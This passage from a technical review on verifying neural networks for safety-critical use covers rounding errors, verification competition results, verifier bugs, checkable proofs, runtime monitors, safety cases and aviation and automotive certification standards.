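For the three numbers above, the limit is 4, which widens the range to between −3 and 5 and so includes both answers. For a sum of 50 products, each between −1 and 1, the limit is about 0.00015. A verifier could add this allowance at every neuron, but the allowances would accumulate from layer to layer and make some true properties impossible to prove. Jia and Rinard note that some verifiers already allow for rounding in plain sums of products. The faster Winograd method of computing image layers has larger errors and would need its own analysis.

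### One counterexample on two machines

Differences in rounding also affected the 2025 verification competition. A counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another, a problem that had not come up in earlier competitions, so Kaulen and colleagues scored the competition both with and without a tolerance.

The tolerance affected some tools that compute bounds as well as the sampling tools. CORA, NeuralSAT and PyRAT had 3,382 "holds" verdicts between them under strict replay and lost 32 of these with the tolerance. α,β-CROWN and nnenum lost none. Some of the 32 may have been correct, since a tolerance can create violations that don't exist in exact arithmetic.

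In 2026 the organisers ran every counterexample on the same version of the program ONNX Runtime. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the verdicts reproducible but does not settle borderline cases for other software. A manufacturer whose product uses a different runtime would have to rerun the counterexamples on that runtime.

For ordinary networks, such cases seem to be uncommon. Manino and colleagues translated networks from an earlier competition into C and reran their known counterexamples. For 206 of the 208 violated properties, at least one counterexample still worked. Rane's strict 32-bit conversions also reproduced every decision, with raw outputs differing by at most 0.0045. A proof that the correct class leads by more than 0.009 would carry over to all these conversions if 0.0045 were a proved limit, but it is only the largest difference Rane observed, so a wider margin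 would be prudent.

### Compressed networks

Compression to 8-bit whole numbers causes much larger differences, and even the conversions that passed Rane's accuracy test changed some decisions. A proof about the original network doesn't cover the compressed one unless someone also bounds the difference between their outputs. Verifying the compressed network itself is usually simpler.

Adding whole numbers is exact, so the order of the additions doesn't affect the sum. The product of two 8-bit numbers is at most 16,384 in size, so a 32-bit total can hold the sum of more than 130,000 such products without overflowing. The program still has to round when it scales the total back to 8 bits, but the designer can specify the rounding rule. Jia and Rinard therefore recommend networks that use whole-number arithmetic as a way around the floating-point problem, and Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point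 arithmetic for a similar reason.

There is less evidence on how well verifiers handle quantized networks. Most or all of the weights in the 2026 competition's traffic-sign networks are −1 or +1. No tool proved any of the 45 properties, but at most nine were true.

### Verifying the code itself

Another approach is to verify the program instead of the idealised network. Software verifiers analyse C code and model each rounding step exactly. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 small C programs, nearly all with a known correct answer. Each tool had 900 seconds of processor time per program.

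On average, the tools gave the right answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong answer for 3%. The remaining runs ended in a timeout, an error or "unknown". The table also shows ESBMC, which solved the most programs among the tools that gave no wrong answers.

| What the program computes | Programs | Average right | Average wrong | Right by ESBMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network layers | 86 | 42% | 4% | 72 |
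| Activation functions | 57 | 25% | 16% | 27 |
| Mathematical functions | 58 | 16% | 14% | 25 |
| Networks with limited slope | 108 | 9.8% | 0% | 16 |
| Logic puzzles as networks | 96 | 7.6% | 4.4% | 16 |
| Approximations of a polynomial | 96 | 6.6% | 0% | 6 |
| Hopfield networks (error correction) | 80 | 5.9% | 3.8% | 0 |
| Controllers from reinforcement learning | 296 | 3% | 0% | 0 |
| Probability density of a system's motion | 35 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

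The tools can handle single layers with two to ten inputs but mostly fail to return useful answers for whole networks. Among the networks with limited slope, ESBMC proved properties only for those with four neurons per layer, though it found some counterexamples for wider ones. In the logic puzzles, it handled at most eight variables. Verifiers that assume exact arithmetic settled similar puzzles with up to 100 variables in the 2026 competition, in about a ninth of the time allowed.

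CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, and was the only tool to solve any of the reinforcement-learning controllers, but it also reported 121 violations that did not exist. PeSCo declared ten unsafe programs safe, which is a more dangerous mistake. The difficulty arises partly because C does not define exactly how functions such as the exponential round. Supplying explicit code for these functions nearly eliminated CBMC's false alarms but made other tools' results worse.

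Progress has been uneven. The 2024 version of ESBMC, which Manino and colleagues help develop, solved 162 programs. The 2025 version solved 231 but gave ten wrong answers. The 2026 version gave no wrong answers but solved only 114.

### Errors in the verifiers

A verifier is a complicated program and can have bugs of its own. The 2023 version of ESBMC gave 295 wrong answers on these programs, mainly because of a mistake in its implementation of a proof technique called k-induction. Nobody noticed the mistake until an earlier version of the benchmark came out.

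When a verifier wrongly reports that a property of a network is proved, the error is hard to detect, because nobody knows the right answer in difficult cases where no tool can find a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tests for these errors with 26 networks trained to give a wrong output at chosen points and to be robust almost everywhere else, so that ordinary attacks miss those points. The networks contain 206 of these planted counterexamples. If a verifier returns "proved" for a region containing one, it must be wrong.

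The 2026 competition included a version by the α,β-CROWN team, with 60 cases on two networks. NeuralSAT had eight incorrect results and α,β-CROWN had one. PyRAT found only seven counterexamples but had no incorrect results, because it left open the cases it couldn't settle.

In the main part of the competition as a whole, eight of the 13 tools had at least one incorrect result:

| Tool | Incorrect results |
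|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

These totals combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples. False proofs are a greater safety risk than invalid counterexamples, which waste an engineer's time, because they may put an unsafe network into service. Agate's developer blames its errors on a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The 2025 competition had fewer tools and fewer errors. Under strict replay, NeuralSAT had five incorrect results, CORA had two, and SobolBox, which does not claim to be sound, had 55.

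### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also output a proof for a much simpler program to check. In the two-neuron network used to explain verification, the proof that y never exceeds 2.5 had three cases. In one of them, x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0, and y = x1 + x2. The proof for this case needs to list only the inequalities x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1. The checker adds them, gets y ≤ 2 and accepts the case. It also confirms that the three cases together cover every input.

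The checker can use exact fractions and doesn't depend on how the verifier found the cases, so a bug in the search can't lead to a false proof. The drawback is the length of the record. Reluplex needed about 37,000 splits per network for the first aircraft property, and the record would need an entry for each resulting case.

Researchers have built a proof checker for Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, and have proved the checker itself correct. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is to require competition tools to supply proofs that can be checked.

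*Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) instead proves part of the verifier VERAPAK correct in advance. VERAPAK splits the input region into smaller boxes, for example a 10 by 8 region into 16 boxes of 2.5 by 2, and passes them to other tools. If it lost a box, the verdict could be wrong even if every other tool worked perfectly. Davis and colleagues used the verification language Dafny to prove that the splitting is correct and that the search ends even if the other tools always return "unknown".

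Their proof has the same gap as proofs about networks, because it covers a model of the algorithm over real numbers, while the actual program is written in Python and rounds its results. The algorithm computes the start of each slice by multiplication and its end by addition. If it cuts the range from 0 to 1 into ten slices in 64-bit arithmetic, the sixth slice ends at 0.6 and the seventh starts at 0.6000000000000001. No 64-bit number lies between them, so the verifier misses no 64-bit input, but the slices no longer cover the whole range as the theorem requires. Davis and colleagues therefore also test the Python code on many generated inputs and check each result against the conditions they proved for the model. The tools that VERAPAK calls still need their own proofs.

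Checked proofs remove doubts about the verifier, but they leave the rounding problem untouched if they describe a network with exact arithmetic.

### Testing the deployed software

A test on the finished device includes all these effects without anyone having to model them. Szász and colleagues describe a network that flips its answer for most inputs on the target machine, so a few ordinary test images run there would expose this simple version of the backdoor. The same images might not expose it on a developer's workstation, and if an attacker made the backdoor respond only to rare inputs, tests on the target machine could miss it too.

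Testing can amount to a proof if there are few enough inputs to try them all. Manino and colleagues found the right answers for some of their programs by trying every possible 32-bit input. For a network with one input between −2 and 3, that takes about 2.15 billion runs, or 36 minutes at a million runs per second. Two unrestricted 32-bit inputs would take more than half a million years at the same speed. Bak and Tran's rounding step for the aircraft networks limits the number of different inputs that can reach the network, so a manufacturer could run all of them on the real hardware.

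If the order of addition varies between runs, a network that passes a test once may later fail on the same input. This can happen only when two scores are almost equal, and a tester can look for such inputs by recording the scores as well as the answers.

Test results also expire more easily than proofs:

| Change | Proof with exact arithmetic | Proof about the C code | Tests on the device |
|---|---|---|---|
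| New weights, or compression to 8 bits | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| New compiler | Still true, but check the rounding again | Still true, if the compiler follows the code exactly | Repeat |
| New chip | Still true, but check the rounding again | Still true, if the chip follows the same arithmetic rules | Repeat |

Having to repeat a test after the software changes matters more for some tests than for others. After a compiler update, a developer can rerun the network on 300,000 stored images in a few minutes, and the labels are still valid, but repeating a road test takes as long as it did the first time.

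## How the methods are combined in a safety case

Engineers who want approval for a learned component usually combine methods, because tests leave untried inputs unchecked and proofs cover only properties that someone has written down. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), by Cofer of the aircraft equipment maker Collins Aerospace, lists tools for aircraft that include network verifiers, dense testing of the input range, detectors for unfamiliar inputs, and monitors that can override the network in flight.

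Engineers combine the results in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. They start with a top claim, such as "the robot stops before it reaches a person", and split it into smaller claims until a single proof, test or analysis can support each one. If the top claim depends on all of them, one unsupported claim undermines the whole argument.

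Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, work out such an argument in a report sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Their hypothetical system keeps an aircraft on the centre line of the runway after touchdown, using neural networks that estimate its position from three cameras. Aviation grades software by design assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down through D, where its effects are minor. Paul and colleagues assumed level A. They have to establish three claims about the learned component:

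- **Intent:** the written requirements match what people want from the system.
- **Correctness:** the component meets those requirements under foreseeable conditions.
- **Innocuity:** nothing in the component beyond the requirements has an unacceptable effect.

Innocuity is the hardest of these to support. In ordinary software, an engineer can look for code that doesn't trace to any requirement and examine what it does, but nobody can trace a network's individual weights to requirements. Paul and colleagues instead list the ways the network could fail and address each with a requirement on the component or on the equipment that receives its output. For example, the flight management system must announce a failure when all three position estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. They acknowledge that such a list is hard to prove complete for a system operating in the real world.

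### Limiting what the network can cause

Proof is much easier if the engineer doesn't have to analyse the network. Suppose a network with a trillion weights requests a torque from a motor, and a limiter keeps the torque between 0 and 400. A three-line proof that the limiter's output stays in this range holds for a network of any size, because it covers every number the network could request.

The limiter is a simple runtime monitor, a program that checks a component during operation and overrides it when necessary. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes the general design, in which a monitor looks for unsafe or unexpected behaviour and switches to a safe alternative. Ideally, engineers formally verify this arrangement so that the system stays safe even if the network misbehaves.

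The monitor has to act while the alternative can still prevent an accident. Suppose a robot drives at up to 1.5 metres per second and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared. It then needs

1.5² / (2 × 1.5) = 0.75 metres

to stop. A learned planner proposes a new speed every tenth of a second, in which the robot can travel at most 0.15 metres. The monitor accepts the proposal only if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.90 metres away. Otherwise it brakes until the robot stands still.

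The proof covers one step at a time. Suppose the robot has at least 0.75 metres of free space ahead. The monitor accepts a proposal only if the robot has at least 0.90 metres, which leaves at least 0.75 metres after the step. If the monitor brakes instead, the robot stops within 0.75 metres. The robot therefore never hits a stationary obstacle, even if the planner proposes speeds at random. The proof assumes that the brakes work, that the robot can't exceed its top speed, and that the monitor has the correct distance to the obstacle.

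Collins tried a similar arrangement for avoiding collisions between aircraft. In the system Cofer describes, a neural planner and a conventional backup planner each proposed a plan, and the monitor predicted where both would lead and selected one. The trials included a deliberately defective network.

Collins engineers used the verifier Marabou on a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. They found that the aircraft always turned away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction, but not from an oncoming one at the minimum distance. Developers can correct faults found by verification before flight, while a monitor running during flight can limit the damage from faults that nobody has found.

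### Monitors that have to see

Unlike a torque limiter, which needs no information about its surroundings, a monitor that prevents collisions needs to know where people are. If it gets this information from a neural network, the hard part of the problem has moved from the planner to the monitor. Paul and colleagues note that when a network receives an unfamiliar input during operation, one usually cannot tell whether its output is correct without information beyond the training data.

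The usual reply is that a monitor can work with much simpler information than the component it guards. A car's planner may have to distinguish a pedestrian from a cyclist and predict where each will go, but its monitor only has to detect whether something solid is ahead, which a laser scanner can often do without machine learning.

Where learned perception is unavoidable, engineers can compare several sources. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) recommended redundant pedestrian detectors with different models and training sets, so that disagreement would reveal possible errors. It also suggested partial specifications. For example, pedestrians are less than nine feet tall, so software can discard any pedestrian detection taller than that. This removes some false alarms, but it can't recover a pedestrian the detector missed.

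Comparison also fails when the sources make the same mistake. In fog, all three of the runway system's cameras might lead to the same wrong position. Even two matching wrong estimates are enough to keep the alarm for three-way disagreement from sounding. Separately written programs and separately trained language models have both failed together far more often than they would if their failures were independent, so engineers can't simply multiply the failure rates of redundant networks to estimate how often they will all fail at once.

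A sensitive monitor causes unnecessary stops. At 30 images per second, if it wrongly stops the robot on one image in 10,000, the robot stops about every five and a half minutes. Requiring ten alarms in a row would prevent most false stops, but ten images take a third of a second, during which the robot travels half a metre.

A monitor also has to stay switched on. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, recounts how an experimental Uber car killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona in 2018. The car's sensors detected her, but the software kept changing how it classified her during the last five seconds. Volvo had equipped the car with automatic braking, but Uber had replaced it with a system that braked only a fraction of a second before the collision.

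### What EASA and Collins verified

The European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA) and Collins published *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, a joint study of how formal methods could support the approval of learned components, in April 2023. Learning assurance is EASA's term for systematically finding and correcting errors in how a component learns from data.

The neural network in the study estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment. Maintenance crews use the estimate on the ground, so the network doesn't control anything in flight. The engineers examined three properties. Stability means that a small change in the sensor data causes only a small change in the estimate. Robustness, as Cofer defines it, concerns inputs near the limits of the conditions the network was designed for. Monotonicity concerns how the estimate responds as measured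 signs of wear develop over time. One would not expect worsening wear to lengthen a bearing's estimated life.

In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) made the problem small enough for existing tools. They replaced the ideal global claim, that a property such as stability holds for every possible history of a bearing, with local claims about small regions around the histories in their test data. They then combined abstract interpretation, the family of bounding methods that includes interval propagation, with a search for counterexamples by simulation.

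This makes the global claim partly statistical. For example, suppose a verifier proves stability around each of 1,000 independent histories that are typical of real use. By the 3/n rule, an engineer can be 95% confident that the proof would fail for fewer than 0.3% of such histories. The proofs cover every small variation of the recorded histories, and the sample is the evidence for other histories. Kirov and colleagues left to future work a closer study of how well the local results represent the global property.

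EASA concluded that formal methods can help meet key certification objectives on stability, robustness and intended behaviour. Its study used statistical methods to check data quality. Developers also mostly use statistics to assess accuracy on new data. In *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, Clavière notes that they typically derive bounds on the prediction error from samples, and presents a formal alternative developed at Collins. For the finished software, Cofer's outline of a planned aviation standard relies on conventional verification, including checks of accuracy and robustness on the target hardware.

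The study is good evidence that verifiers can contribute to certification, but the component it examined is far simpler than a vision system. EASA found that the tools still needed to scale better and apply more widely. *Benchmark* (Kirov and Rollini, 2024) presents the bearing network as a public test problem for tool developers. Cofer thought that small networks with a few well-defined sensor inputs could be approved even at level A, but that complex networks couldn't yet meet the same objectives.

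### A warehouse robot's protective stop

The warehouse robot in TR 5469 has a learned component in a more dangerous place. Its protective stop relies on a neural network that estimates distances from camera images. Conventional software turns these distances into a 3D view and stops the motor if anything is too close. In the Bureau of Indian Standards text, the designers isolate this stop from the navigation software, so it is a monitor for the rest of the robot.

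The committee gives no speeds or distances, but the robot from the earlier braking example can supply them. Suppose that braking starts at most 0.2 seconds after a person comes into view, and that the estimated distance is wrong by at most 0.2 metres. For a person standing still, the robot has to react at

0.2 × 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.2 = 1.25 metres.

If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, they cover another 1.92 metres in the 1.2 seconds the robot takes to react and stop, so the limit has to be 3.17 metres. Each of the four methods can support one of the claims behind this calculation.

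| Method | Claim | Evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | The software orders a stop if any point in the robot's path appears closer than 3.17 metres | A proof about the checking code for every possible set of distances | The distances may be wrong |
| Performance testing (response time) | Braking starts within 0.2 seconds | Timed runs on the robot's own computer under full load | The computer may slow down in conditions nobody tried |
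| Model-based testing | Distances are accurate to 0.2 metres for every pair of listed conditions | Simulated warehouse scenes with known distances | A condition may be missing from the list, such as a glass door |
| Interface testing | Invalid camera or distance data lead to a stop | Black images, repeated images and distances set to NaN | A valid set of distances may omit a person |

The proof covers any distances the network might produce, so it doesn't depend on the network's size. The programmer can also make the check handle NaN safely by letting the robot continue only if every distance is at least 3.17 metres.

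The measurements and the proof depend on each other. If a new computer increases the response time from 0.2 to 0.4 seconds, the robot and the person get 0.62 metres closer before braking begins. The old proof of the code still holds, but 3.17 metres is no longer enough, so the engineer has to raise the limit or reduce the speed.

The engineer needs probabilistic testing to establish how often the network misses a person in a real warehouse, because none of the four rows establishes this. Testing 3,000 independent encounters without a miss would bound the miss rate at 0.1%, by the 3/n rule. A robot that meets someone in its path 50 times a day for 250 days a year has 12,500 encounters, so this bound still allows about 12 misses a year.

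Adding a laser scanner with the same miss rate would reduce this to one joint miss in 80 years if the two systems failed independently. The safety case would need separate evidence of that independence, since the same obstruction might hide a person from both. Halving the speed would also help, because it would cut the braking distance to a quarter.

For the network itself, the committee suggests measuring accuracy for individual pixels, whole images, sequences and the full data set. It also recommends setting the stopping criteria in advance and testing combinations of factors as well as single ones. In another annex, it expects some numerical or formal analysis of stability for the most demanding requirements. A verifier might prove, for example, that slight camera noise can't change the distances estimated from a recorded image by more than 0.2 metres. This would support the accuracy claim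 for slightly noisy versions of that image, but it wouldn't show that the original estimates were right.

### What assessors ask for

Car makers faced the same mismatch between standards and learned components years earlier. Salay and colleagues examined ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, and found that it assumed engineers could fully specify each component. Of the 75 software techniques in the standard, 34 concerned individual components. Some of these, such as testing boundary values, applied to neural networks unchanged, others needed adapting, and a rule against using one variable name for several purposes had no equivalent in a network.

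They recommended accepting partial specifications for perception and adding protection around the network, for instance by restricting it to actions already known to be safe. They advised against letting one network steer a car directly from raw sensor data, because retraining can change its internal structure and leave assessors with no stable parts to examine. In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles that calls for an assurance argument supported by evidence.

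In aviation, the evidence an applicant has to provide depends on the regulator. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, compares the two main regulators. EASA is writing general guidance first. It initially accepts only learned components below levels A and B, trained on labelled examples before installation. Applicants have to test these components on independent data, give quantified bounds on their error for new inputs, and show that conversion to the aircraft's software hasn't degraded them.

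The FAA started with individual projects. It agreed with Collins on how to demonstrate compliance for a small level D neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The network had to meet all the requirements of that level, even though the pilot decides whether to follow its advice.

For future applications, the FAA wants evidence about six characteristics of the trained network: its precision, its behaviour inside and outside its intended conditions, its expected error, the confidence in its results, its sensitivity to changes in the input, and the completeness of its data. Formal verification can contribute directly to the evidence on sensitivity, while estimating expected error requires representative samples. The FAA is also concerned that the planned international standard for learned components focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished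 network.

This standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is late. In August 2025, the joint committee writing it aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE G-34/EUROCAE WG-114, 2025). *WG-114*, the committee's page at the European standards body EUROCAE, lists it as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee hasn't agreed on guidance for A and B. A level A runway system like the one Paul and colleagues describe would therefore fall outside that edition.

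In Europe, EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the framework to individual areas of aviation. By June 2026, a third issue of EASA's guidance was open for comment, according to ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views of AI based* (2026).

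For industry in general, the successor to TR 5469 will have three parts. ISO/IEC registered Part 1, on requirements, as a project in May 2024. Part 2 will give guidance. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for it covers using conventional safety functions to keep an AI system safe, which is the principle behind runtime monitors. Part 3 will give worked examples. The vote on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, and national committees can still ask for changes at the committee draft stage. The IEC has also been revising IEC 61508, and a new edition may change the list of techniques that TR 5469 interprets for AI.

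Until the new series is ready, TR 5469 may have more influence than its status suggests. Ladkin points out that courts and other organisations treat IEC documents as a guide to good practice, even when they contain no requirements. He also argues that the report's description of an AI system leaves out some real designs, such as a NASA fighter aircraft whose neural network adjusted the controls and kept learning in flight. The FAA avoids this case for now by limiting its first approvals to networks that do not change after installation.
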